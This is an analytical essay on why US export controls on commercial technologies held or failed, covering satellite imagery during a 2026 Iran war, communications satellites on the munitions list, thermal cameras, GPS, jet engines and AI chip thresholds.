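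On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed about 175 people. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. Reporters used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify it as probably an American Tomahawk. A US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), from the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Planet's images were central to the reporters' work. Under the rules Planet adopted a few days later, reporters would have received them two weeks late or not at all.

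Researchers have used commercial satellite images to find mass graves in Ukraine and internment camps in China. In 2022 American officials wanted the images in the news because they showed what the Russian army was doing. Those officials would have found it awkward to run a licensing system that treated the images as weapons.

Withholding American satellite images did not keep the damage to American bases secret either. Because those images were unavailable, the *Washington Post* relied on satellite pictures of Iranian strikes published by Iranian media, and compared 109 of them with free European images. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the newspaper counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

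The restrictions fell hardest on people with the fewest alternatives. Iran had a satellite and friendly suppliers. Large newspapers could buy images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, or from resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. Small aid groups and local reporters had relied on Planet, an American company whose daily coverage no foreign company matches. Single images are a commodity, but daily images of the whole world still come mainly from Planet.

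Washington has some influence over foreign suppliers, although the 2020 rule treats them as beyond its reach. Kelevitch reports that by July the European Union's export-control system had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American request. A friendly government granted that delay, and China would be unlikely to do the same.

American companies may eventually lose business over the restrictions, as American software companies feared they would from encryption controls. After Ukraine lost access in 2025, other governments became more interested in having their own satellites, and the war with Iran gave the Gulf states a stronger reason. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres, built in partnership with a Finnish company. Planet has opened a factory in Berlin that can build up to 60 satellites a year with a resolution of about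 30 centimetres, and Planet (2026) presents the factory as a way for Germany and Europe to control their own satellites.

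## What happened when communications satellites were put back on the munitions list?

Most encryption left the munitions list in 1996 and never returned, but commercial communications satellites, which relay television, telephone calls and data, did return. Presidents moved them to the Commerce list in two steps, in 1992 and 1996. Congress put them back on the munitions list in March 1999, along with the parts made for them, and most stayed there until 2014. Critics of export controls often cite the steep fall in the American share of the satellite market that followed, but much else happened to the industry in the same years.

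### The failed Chinese launches

In the 1990s American companies built most of the world's commercial communications satellites, and China sold launches on its Long March rockets. Sending an American satellite to China for launch counted as an export even if its owner was Australian. The Reagan administration first allowed such exports in 1988. The decision was sensitive because the Long March rockets grew out of China's long-range missiles and used some of the same boosters. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, Congress suspended such exports unless the President signed a waiver, and Presidents Bush and Clinton signed 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects.

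Launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996. *China* (Kan, 2003), a study for Congress, describes how the satellites' manufacturers helped investigate the failures. After a rocket destroyed a Hughes satellite in January 1995, Hughes engineers worked with Chinese engineers for months. The Defense Department later concluded that Hughes had pointed out serious flaws in how the Chinese calculated the forces on the rocket's nose cone. A single Commerce Department licensing officer had approved the release of Hughes's findings to China without consulting the Defense or State departments.

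In February 1996 another Long March rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by Loral. Chinese engineers blamed a bad solder joint in the guidance system, and the insurers wanted confirmation from outside China. Loral assembled a committee of engineers from several satellite companies, who met the Chinese in California and then in Beijing. Loral gave the Chinese the committee's report before consulting the State Department. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a study of the American space industry, quotes a congressional account that the report suggested two other possible points of failure and, in the Defense Department's view, very likely led China to the true cause.

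Loral's meetings took place before the last satellites moved to Commerce in November 1996. The government complained that the company had helped China without a licence it already needed, so returning satellites to the State Department would not by itself have prevented this. The Hughes case was a better argument for the change.

In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that the Justice Department was investigating both companies. Two months earlier President Clinton had signed a waiver for another Loral satellite, and Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. Justice Department investigators reportedly found no evidence that the donations had bought the waiver, but by then Congress had held more than a dozen hearings. Clinton signed the law returning satellites to the munitions list on 17 October 1998, though he strongly opposed that part of it.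 The law also required a licence for any investigation of a failed launch, and it required the government to monitor launches in countries that were not NATO members or other close allies.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the transfer to the Cox committee, the House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox that also examined China's use of American computers. But the committee approved its report only on 30 December 1998, and it published a declassified version in May 1999, after the transfer. All nine members agreed that Hughes and Loral had illegally given China information that made its rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles. The Justice Department dropped its investigations. Loral settled with the State Department for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

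### How one part could make a satellite a munition

The Commerce rules make an allowance for foreign products with less than 25 per cent controlled American content, but the arms rules do not. If a French company built a satellite for a Brazilian operator and fitted one American connector designed for spacecraft, the connector still counted as a munition, so the company needed the State Department's permission to deliver the satellite. If the customer was Chinese, American sanctions on arms exports ruled out the sale unless the President waived them.

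In *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* (2009), Chao told Congress that even a simple bolt had become a munition this way, and that people who had helped draft the law had not intended it. He had co-chaired a working group on the space industry at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), a study that Congress had requested, adds that no other country controlled foreign satellites just because they contained its parts. The President could not fix the problem because satellites were kept on the munitions list by statute, the only dual-use products treated this way.

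European companies responded by designing satellites without American parts. In the early 2000s the French manufacturer Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" satellite, named after the arms regulations it avoided. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, European officials studied the problem for a year, and French components replaced American ones in a star tracker, the instrument that works out which way a spacecraft is pointing. American companies also said that the European Space Agency was paying to develop rival products.

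The State Department rarely refused permission. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 per cent of them without conditions, and denied or returned only 0.3 per cent. Customers objected to the delay and the uncertainty. An American company needed approval before it could discuss technical details with a foreign buyer or insurer, and by 2006 approval took more than three months on average. A European manufacturer using American parts also had to consider whether Washington would let it sell the finished satellite to future customers.

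### How much of the market did American companies lose?

The best-known figure is a fall in the US market share from 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent afterwards. It appears in The Space Review's 2006 essay *The effects of export control on the space industry*, which does not explain how the shares were calculated. Later that year CSIS gave the same numbers in nearly the same words, as quoted in Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006). Writers still repeat them, for example in New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap*.

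The Air Force Research Laboratory made more careful comparisons, using industry revenue surveys and the government's records of launches.

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

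Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are the large, expensive kind that most operators bought. The other commercial satellites of the 1990s flew lower, in fleets such as Iridium and Globalstar, and mostly came from American companies. Once those fleets were complete, the American share of all launches would have dropped under any export rules. This probably explains much of why the American share fell by 19 percentage points for all communications satellites but by 10 points for geostationary ones.

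The change in the law does not explain even the full 10 points. Customers usually order a satellite two or three years before it is launched, so many of those launched between 1999 and 2001 were ordered before March 1999. Six of the 10 points had been lost by then.

Orders show the effect sooner than launches do. The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, counted geostationary orders won by American and European companies. The American companies won 19 of about 25 in 1997 and 13 of about 29 in 2000. The drop is sharp, but 1997 was their best year, and the launch records suggest that 2000 was unusually bad. American companies built 62 per cent of the geostationary satellites launched from 2002 to 2006, which they could hardly have done if they had kept winning fewer than half the orders.

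### Other explanations

Demand for satellites collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended, and commercial launches worldwide fell from 35 in 2000 to 16 in 2001. The smaller market explains why American companies earned less, but it would have lowered their market share only if their customers cut back more than other companies' customers did.

Exchange rates may also explain part of the American decline. The euro lost about 30 per cent of its value against the dollar between January 1999 and October 2000, which made European satellites cheaper just as American ones came under the arms rules. It did not return to its starting value until 2003. Many of the satellites launched from 2002 to 2006 were therefore ordered while the euro was weak, so launch records are not enough to separate the effect of the exchange rate from that of the arms rules. The euro's later recovery raised the dollar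 value of any sales priced in euros, so the revenue figures may overstate the American decline.

European manufacturers were also improving with their governments' help. They introduced three new basic satellite designs between 2002 and 2006, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. European governments invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, and France owned part of Alcatel. Some of that investment was a reaction to the American rules, but Europe wanted its own space industry anyway.

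The strongest evidence that the munitions list hurt American satellite sales comes from individual contracts. The Space Review reports that the Arab operator Arabsat left its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, in 2003 mainly because it feared export licence delays, and that Telesat Canada chose a European satellite for similar reasons. American companies also decided not to bid for an estimated three to six contracts outside China. These accounts rest partly on conversations with satellite executives, who had reason to blame the rules, but a weak euro would not explain the choices they describe.

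The effect on sales to China is less clear. Hughes's $450 million sale of a mobile-telephone satellite to an Asian consortium is a well-known lost sale, but the Clinton administration refused it in February 1999, while the satellite was still on the Commerce list. From September 2001, US sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan also blocked satellite exports to China. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American controls since 1999. Kan, however, lists orders that Hong Kong companies partly owned by Chinese state firms placed with Hughes in 2000 and Loral in 2001.

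In a mandatory government survey covered by the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost sales between 2003 and 2006 to the arms rules. This was about 17 per cent of their foreign sales but only about 1 per cent of their total sales, because most of their customers were American. The survey left out opportunities that companies never pursued. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for manufacturers, put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the survey's annual average.

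The change seems to have reduced American manufacturers' share of the geostationary market by a few percentage points, not 33, and to have lost them a noticeable part of their foreign sales. Small suppliers suffered most. Complying with export controls cost the big manufacturers the equivalent of about 1 per cent of their foreign sales, and the smallest companies almost 8 per cent. One small company said it was leaving the space business, partly because some foreign customers refused to buy anything that needed an American arms licence.

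### Did the change slow China?

Congress wanted to stop China from learning rocketry from American companies, and the law probably helped. China made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002, partly because of the missile sanctions. With no American satellites on Chinese rockets, American engineers had no more Chinese launch failures to investigate.

The investigations that worried Congress had already happened when satellites returned to the munitions list. From October 1996 to the end of 2002, China reported 27 successful launches in a row, a run that began more than two years before that change. How much Hughes and Loral contributed to this success is disputed. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no American technology in the missiles China had deployed, and thought that help from other countries probably mattered more. It still concluded that the information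 transferred could improve China's missiles. The admiral commanding American forces in the Pacific said in 1998 that any transfers had improved them "only incrementally".

China's own programme continued after it lost foreign customers, making two non-commercial launches in 1998 and five in 2002. In October 2001 China's main space company agreed to buy parts from Alcatel for a new communications satellite, the DFH-4. By 2006 China had sold satellites of this design to Nigeria and Venezuela, and The Space Review attributes those sales to the buyers' fear of American export policy.

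Chao told Congress that the controls might have slowed other countries' space programmes or made them more expensive, but had not stopped them. The controls might even have encouraged countries that had been happy to use American components to make their own. Young (2009), another co-chair of the CSIS group, named India as an example in *Record Testimony*. The group included several people from the industry. Its argument is plausible for components, since a country that cannot rely on a foreign supplier has a reason to make its own. The argument is weaker for China, because the Chinese government wanted its own rockets and satellites long before 1999.

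### The partial return of 2014

Commercial communications satellites were widely available, but they were less like a commodity than Young's phrase "a widely available commodity" suggests. A geostationary satellite cost $200 million or more, and one of a handful of companies sold it to a buyer it knew well. Officials could keep track of every satellite they licensed. Their difficulty was that a customer who disliked the American rules could buy from France instead.

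The Defense and State departments accepted this argument in an interim report in May 2011, and more fully in 2012. They concluded that munitions controls on satellites available elsewhere did not protect national security. The controls also discouraged customers from buying American parts, which left the US government knowing less about other countries' space programmes. In January 2013 President Obama signed a law that restored the President's power to move satellites between the lists, and in 2014 the administration moved most commercial communications satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department's list. Military and intelligence satellites, the most capable imaging satellites, and technical help with foreign launches stayed on the munitions list.

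The new rules restored the 25 per cent allowance for foreign satellites with American parts, but not for sales to countries under an American arms embargo. A European company that wants to sell a satellite to China still needs American permission if the satellite contains even one American connector designed for spacecraft, and the Departments of Defense and State planned for officials to refuse such requests by default. For those sales, European manufacturers still have a reason to avoid American parts.

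## Which controls held after civilian markets grew, and why?

Most writing about export controls on commercial technology covers the ones that failed, because those led to lobbying campaigns, hearings and, in one case, an advertisement. Controls that kept working left much less of a record. Even Lewis, whose essay is largely a list of failures, acknowledges "a few successes" and gives designs for parts of military jet engines as his example.

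An export control can stay in force without keeping the technology from the armies it targets. Thermal cameras and satellite navigation receivers became consumer goods but still have export limits, so the rules can be compared with what foreign buyers can get. This comparison is harder for jet engines because the United States mainly guards the knowledge of how to make them.

### Thermal cameras

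A thermal camera makes a picture from the heat that objects give off, so it works in complete darkness. Its main part is a detector, a grid of tiny heat-sensing pixels. The most sensitive cameras have a refrigerating unit to cool the detector. Uncooled cameras work at about room temperature and are less sensitive, but smaller and cheaper.

Until 2009 the United States required a licence to export most uncooled cameras to any country except Canada. A rule in the Federal Register (2009) removed this requirement for exports to 36 countries of cameras with no more than 111,000 pixels (enough for a 384 by 288 grid) and 60 frames a second. The buyer could not be military or plan to build the camera into another product, and exporters had to report these sales twice a year. Cameras above either limit still needed a licence, while those running at 9 frames a second or fewer already faced lighter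 rules.

A thermal camera's frame rate matters for aiming at moving targets. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.5 metres between frames at 9 frames a second, and 23 centimetres at 60. The slower rate is enough for finding heat leaking from a roof. Software can sometimes raise a camera's frame rate after it has been sold, so the 2009 rule also required a licence to export software that raised the rate above 9 frames a second. Enforcing that part means controlling a file, which is much easier to copy than a camera.

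The rule also applied to foreign weapons. A Swedish company that put one of these American cameras into an armoured vehicle generally needed American permission to sell the vehicle abroad, however small the American share of its value. This resembles the treatment of satellites with American connectors, although the cameras were on the Commerce list.

Export controls did not stop uncooled cameras from becoming available abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) surveyed 45 American makers and sellers of night-vision equipment and found clear evidence that buyers could get uncooled detectors and cameras of every size from countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. These countries were Belarus, China, India, Israel, Singapore and Taiwan, though the last three said they followed its rules. The companies surveyed had an interest in reporting foreign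 competition, but in 2024 the bureau came to the same view and acted on it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) describes the cameras as "mainstream commercial products" made in many places, including China. During the pandemic, people had used them at building entrances to check visitors for fever, but an allied army needed a licence to do the same with an American camera. The bureau had approved thousands of applications for close allies and refused none, so it dropped the requirement for those countries' armed forces.

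The remaining controls cover the more sensitive parts and buyers. Detectors sold separately still need a licence, even for close allies, and so do most cameras for foreign armed forces or for use in foreign weapons. The 2009 rule restricted even the slow cameras if they were for certain military uses in China. But the Department of Energy describes small uncooled cameras as ideal for drone reconnaissance, and armies can buy them from Chinese companies if they cannot get them from American ones.

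The 2012 survey found almost no exports of cooled detectors for mixed civilian and military use, and American sales were mostly military. The control on these detectors may be working, but there has been no consumer market to test it.

### Satellite navigation

The US Defense Department built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces and gave civilians a separate open signal. A receiver calculates its position by timing signals from several satellites. Until May 2000 the government deliberately made the open signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability. Ending it required no changes to receivers, and Clinton (2000) said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that civilians would be able to fix their positions up to ten times more accurately.

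Another part of the government, the Coast Guard, had already been undoing the degradation. Its stations at known positions measured the error in the GPS signal and broadcast corrections that gave ships a position accurate to within one to three metres. According to *Selective Availability*, a government page of questions and answers, switching off the degradation would barely change the accuracy of this service. The corrections must therefore have been cancelling most of the degradation for anyone in range with the right equipment.

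Clinton gave two military reasons for ending Selective Availability. Threat assessments had found that doing so would have "minimal impact on national security", and the armed forces had shown they could deny GPS signals within a single region. Selective Availability could only work everywhere at once, so degrading an enemy's navigation also degraded that of American truck drivers. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next satellites without the feature.

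Limits on receivers have lasted longer. An old version of the munitions list, reproduced in Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV*, covered receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots (about 510 metres per second) or more. By the time Kim's *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (2022) set out the rules for a government advisory board, the altitude limit was gone, and the speed limit was 600 metres per second for receivers designed for aircraft. The speed limit comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries to restrict missile technology. Receivers that can decrypt the military signal are also controlled.

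An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, well below the speed limit on GPS receivers, so the limit barely affects civilian customers and no industry has had much reason to campaign against it. The 40-bit limit on encryption, by contrast, denied banks and online shops the stronger encryption they wanted. The speed limit's survival does not show that it stops anyone, since a government that can build a long-range missile may well be able to build a receiver for it.

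The United States loosened its controls on anti-jam antennas after civilians began to want them. These antennas combine several elements so that the receiver ignores signals from the direction of a jammer. In September 2025 the State Department moved many of them from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, according to GPS World's *CRPAs for PNT removed from ITAR list* (2025). K&L Gates' *ITAR Final Rule Revises the USML and Adds New License Exemption* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that some anti-jam systems with a critical military advantage stayed on the list. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation, argued in *US ITAR excluding CRPA antennas for PNT* that the restriction had cost American companies business and left many users exposed to jamming for longer than necessary.

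The United States' ability to degrade or deny GPS also gave other governments a reason to build their own systems. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* gives independence as the chief reason for Europe's system. CSIS (2004) traced the project partly to distrust of the United States and quoted French president Jacques Chirac's warning that Europe would become an "American vassal" without it. Europe still wanted its own system after Selective Availability ended. In March 2002 the State Department said it saw "no compelling need for Galileo" because GPS was free and improving, and the European Union rejected the criticism, according to CORDIS's *No need for Galileo says USA*.

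China's motives are harder to establish. In *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, Chan reported a retired senior officer's claim that China built its own satellite navigation system because of what its army suffered in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. If Chinese forces did suddenly lose an accurate signal there, Selective Availability cannot have been the cause, because it was not regional. The project also began before the crisis, in the mid-1980s, according to *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014). They found that early progress was slow because money was short and some leaders saw no point in replacing a free service. In 2010, GPS still had 95 per cent of China's market for receivers.

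Free access to GPS therefore probably did more than any American export rule to delay China's system, BeiDou. But by 2022 BeiDou was one of four global systems in operation, alongside those of the United States, Russia and the European Union (NDU Press, 2022).

### The Bucy report

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that the United States was controlling the wrong things. It is usually called the Bucy report, after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the electronics company Texas Instruments. The panel studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and was mainly concerned with exports to communist countries.

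The panel distinguished between owning a product and being able to make it. A country that learns to design and manufacture a machine, instead of only buying one, can make thousands and then improve on them. The panel thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed current manufacturing methods. Buyers gained know-how when a company set out to teach them, usually over several years in which they tried something, got stuck and asked again.

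The panel ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Building a complete factory for the customer and granting licences that included extensive teaching ranked at the top. Product sales without maintenance data ranked near the bottom, along with sales brochures and trade exhibits. The panel admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, although its four industry groups had largely agreed on it.

An exporter also cannot take back know-how once it has taught it, whereas it can stop sending spare parts for a machine. The panel therefore judged buyers' promises of civilian use worthless for know-how and weak for most products.

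The panel thought the Commerce Department, which was receiving more than 200 licence applications a day, spent too much time on ordinary sales. It wanted the department to free most products from control and concentrate on know-how, the few products with direct military value, and "keystone" equipment. This is the one special machine that a production line of otherwise ordinary machines needs in order to work. Lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, are an example today.

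The panel did not expect controls to last forever. When two countries are improving a technology in small steps, the one behind gradually catches up despite controls, so officials should ask how much time refusing an export would gain. When the leading country has made a jump that others do not understand, it should protect the key elements completely.

Many of the panel's members worked for companies that exported products, and its advice would have made their sales easier. But the panel also wanted tighter limits on licences and factories, which some companies were eager to sell. A more serious weakness is that the panel relied on its members' own experience and did not follow a set of past transfers to see which ones had worked.

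### The hot parts of jet engines

Jet engines fit the Bucy report's argument best. The turbine blades just behind the combustion chamber work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Internal cooling passages and heat-resistant coatings help them survive, and in many engines each blade is also cast as a single crystal to withstand the heat. A rival can buy an engine, cut up a blade and measure it, but cannot tell from it the furnace settings or how the maker learned to avoid cracks. This is tacit know-how, which people acquire by doing the work and drawings do not fully capture. The panel noted that most of the basic science was public.

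Gas turbine engines have their own category on the munitions list, and the arms rules cover technical data as well as hardware. American engine makers also had their own reasons for secrecy. The panel found that in the other three industries, some company would usually sell what its competitors kept to themselves. American engine makers did not, and the panel attributed this to the small number of suppliers, long development times and the large investment required.

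Foreign engine makers were less reliable. A recent incident, which the panel did not name, had persuaded it that the international industry responded to communist offers much as other industries did. The incident may have been the British manufacturer Rolls-Royce's agreement in December 1975 to license its Spey military engine to China. Chinese factories needed more than twenty years to make a fully domestic version.

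That delay makes Lewis's example less clear. He supports it only by observing that the control covered know-how as much as products. If a country struggles to make a good engine even with a licence, a country without one might struggle for the same reasons, so it's hard to say how much of the delay the American control caused. China's C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023, still flies on engines made by a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. This at least fits the panel's advice to sell products and keep the know-how.

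### Where the know-how argument falls short

The communications satellite case supports the panel's ranking. After a failed launch, Hughes engineers gave China help that closely resembled the teaching the panel ranked highest. China learned very little from the connectors and bolts that the 1998 law also classified as munitions.

The argument is much weaker for encryption. Researchers had published the methods, and a program has no manufacturing process to keep secret. Anyone with a copy has the full capability and can make more copies for free, so officials have no know-how to guard separately from the product.

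It also fits poorly with the case of BeiDou's atomic clocks, which a navigation satellite needs because an error in timing becomes an error in position. An early satellite with only Chinese clocks had timing problems, and later ones also carried Swiss clocks. China benefited from the Swiss clocks as finished products, and Pollpeter and colleagues found no evidence that it had copied them, though they could not rule it out. The panel's separate test for products, based on what a product lets its owner do, might have covered the clocks. But Switzerland was outside CoCom, and the panel had already named it as a neutral country through which technology might leak.

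Thermal cameras are an intermediate case. The United States lifted licence requirements for many cameras but kept them for the detectors, as the panel might have advised. Chinese companies later made the equipment themselves, which the panel had expected to happen with technologies that improve in small steps.

### Five factors compared

The controllability test of the 1990s was designed for computers. The table uses five broader factors, which also apply to knowledge and services. Most entries are judgements based on the cases, not measurements.

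| Technology | Cost of copying | Suppliers | Tacit know-how | How visible a transfer is | Agreement among allies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Almost nothing | Hundreds of products from 35 countries by 1999 | Low | Hardly visible | Weak | Most limits gone by 2000 |
| Fast computers | Falling quickly, through clusters | Few for the fastest, many for the rest | Moderate | High for a supercomputer, low for a server | Good between the US and Japan | Limit raised again and again |
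| Satellite images | Nothing for an image, high for a satellite | Several countries, but one company for daily coverage | Moderate | High at the operator, low after a sale | Weak | Most limits eased, then informal ones in 2026 |
| Communications satellites | Very high | A handful | High | High | Poor | Most left the munitions list in 2014 |
| Uncooled thermal cameras | Moderate | Many, including Chinese companies | Moderate, mostly in the detector | Low | Partial | Loosened for allies, kept for others |
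| Satellite navigation | Low for a receiver, billions of dollars for a system | Many for receivers, four for global systems | Low for receivers, high for clocks | Low for receivers | Good on missiles, poor on relying on GPS | Degradation ended, speed limit kept |
| Hot parts of jet engines | Very high | Very few | Very high | High for a factory, low for one hired engineer | Doubtful in 1976 | Still controlled |

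The factors explain the extreme cases well, but the cases in between less well. Encryption software was easy to copy by every factor, and jet engine parts are hard to copy by most of them.

Judging by cost, suppliers and know-how, the control on communications satellites should have held about as well as the one on jet engines. It failed commercially because customers needed only one foreign supplier willing to sell without American parts. The two main countries supplying fast computers cooperated, and the biggest machines were easy to see. The limit on fast computers still went out of date because ordinary computers below it kept getting faster, which none of the five factors measures.

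The factors also leave out how much a government wants a technology. GPS was free, yet Europe and China each spent billions on their own global navigation systems. The factors don't explain Planet's restrictions on its Middle East images in 2026 either, which probably had more to do with its US government contracts.

The speed limit on navigation receivers is the clearest example of a control that held when it should have collapsed long ago. Receivers are cheap, many companies make them, and a buyer can carry one across a border in a pocket. The limit has lasted partly because hardly any civilian customer would ever use a receiver above that speed.

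## Are AI chips following the path of the supercomputers?

The fastest AI chips sell mainly to ordinary companies, unlike the fastest satellite navigation receivers. But the United States has required licences to sell the fastest chips to China since 2022, and it identifies them with a speed score much like the one it once used for supercomputers.

Training and running an AI model consist mostly of simple multiplications, and an AI chip does a huge number of them at the same time. Nvidia, an American company that started out making graphics chips for video games, designs most AI chips and still sells gaming cards built on similar technology.

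### Scoring a chip

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 100 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,600. If the same chip does 200 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers, it also scores 1,600 at that length. When a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

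Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Officials added it in 2023 because a buyer can make up for slow chips by linking more of them together, as people had done with clusters of ordinary computers. A small chip with a high density is well suited to this even if its own TPP is low.

The table works out both scores for three chips from Nvidia's published specifications.

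| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, for data centres | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 |
| RTX 4090, for gaming | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |
| H20, for data centres in China | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |

Under the rule of October 2023, a data-centre chip needed a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. The H100 meets both tests by a wide margin. A gaming card was exempt if its TPP was below 4,800, whatever its density. The RTX 4090's TPP was about 10 per cent too high for the exemption.

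A second, milder set of limits covered data-centre chips just below these. Sellers had to notify the government before shipping a chip to China if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls short of the first test by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 of density. Nvidia used the same silicon design as the H100 but switched off most of the computing units. This reduced the TPP, and also the density, because the chip's area stayed the same.

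Like MTOPS, the old measure for computers, TPP does not count the time a processor spends waiting for data. The H20 exchanges data with its memory at 4 trillion bytes a second, compared with 3.35 trillion for the H100. The speed of running a trained model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, could keep up with the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, on some of this work.

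### Chips just under the line

Nvidia had designed chips to fit the rules before the H20. The original rule, of October 2022, required a licence only if a chip reached a TPP of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 billion bytes a second. Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the A100, had a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 billion bytes a second. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, nearly the same chip with its connections slowed to 400 billion. It later did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

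The 2023 rule dropped the test of connection speed, which put the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then released the H20 and the RTX 4090 D, a Chinese version of its gaming card that had about a tenth of the computing units removed and a TPP of 4,707. In April 2025 the government stopped relying on thresholds for the H20 and sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company without a general rule. That summer it agreed to license the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

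The limits on computers caught desktops in the same way, because a score based on arithmetic does not show how a customer will use a machine. Lawmakers are still proposing exceptions. An amendment to one of the bills now before Congress, submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026, would exclude chips not meant for data centres. It would also exclude ordinary central processors, which are not built for AI but score higher as manufacturers add more cores.

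Officials kept raising the limit on computers, but between 2022 and 2025 they mostly tightened the limits on chips. The threshold of 4,800 did not change, while Nvidia's best products moved further above it.

### Country tiers and the 25 per cent charge

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, most countries could import only a limited total amount of computing power, and China and other countries under an arms embargo remained shut out. The rule resembled the four-tier system for computers in 1996 and also included the first control on model weights. Allies and the industry protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

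President Trump then allowed sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory and the same TPP. The rule of January 2026 let officials consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, has a TPP of about 20,900, so this time officials seem to have set the limit to suit existing products. They had also raised the limit for computers in 2002 to suit a server that manufacturers planned to sell.

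*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how the charge works. The government wanted 25 per cent of the price, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The government therefore requires every chip to pass through an independent laboratory in the United States on its way from Taiwan to China, and collects the money as an import tariff. The rule also caps the number of each model sold to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. CNAS estimated that this would allow sales equivalent to 890,000 H200s, about twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre at the time.

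Few of those chips seem to have reached China legally. CNAS reported that Chinese customs officers had told agents not to let H200s in, and that the government had advised companies to buy them only if necessary. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips. Computer sellers in the 1990s did not face this kind of resistance from their customers' governments.

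### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips. A data centre in Malaysia could legally import Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed off most of this trade. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

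Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the licensing threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H200s. Linked data centres that work as one count together, so the rule covers whole clusters, unlike the old limits on single computers. The H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so renting the same set-up abroad to a Chinese company would now require a licence.

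A company could still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected providers. These would be of little use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but they could answer users' questions, which can go to separate machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarizes a chip research company's work, reports an expectation that Chinese developers will train models at home and run them overseas.

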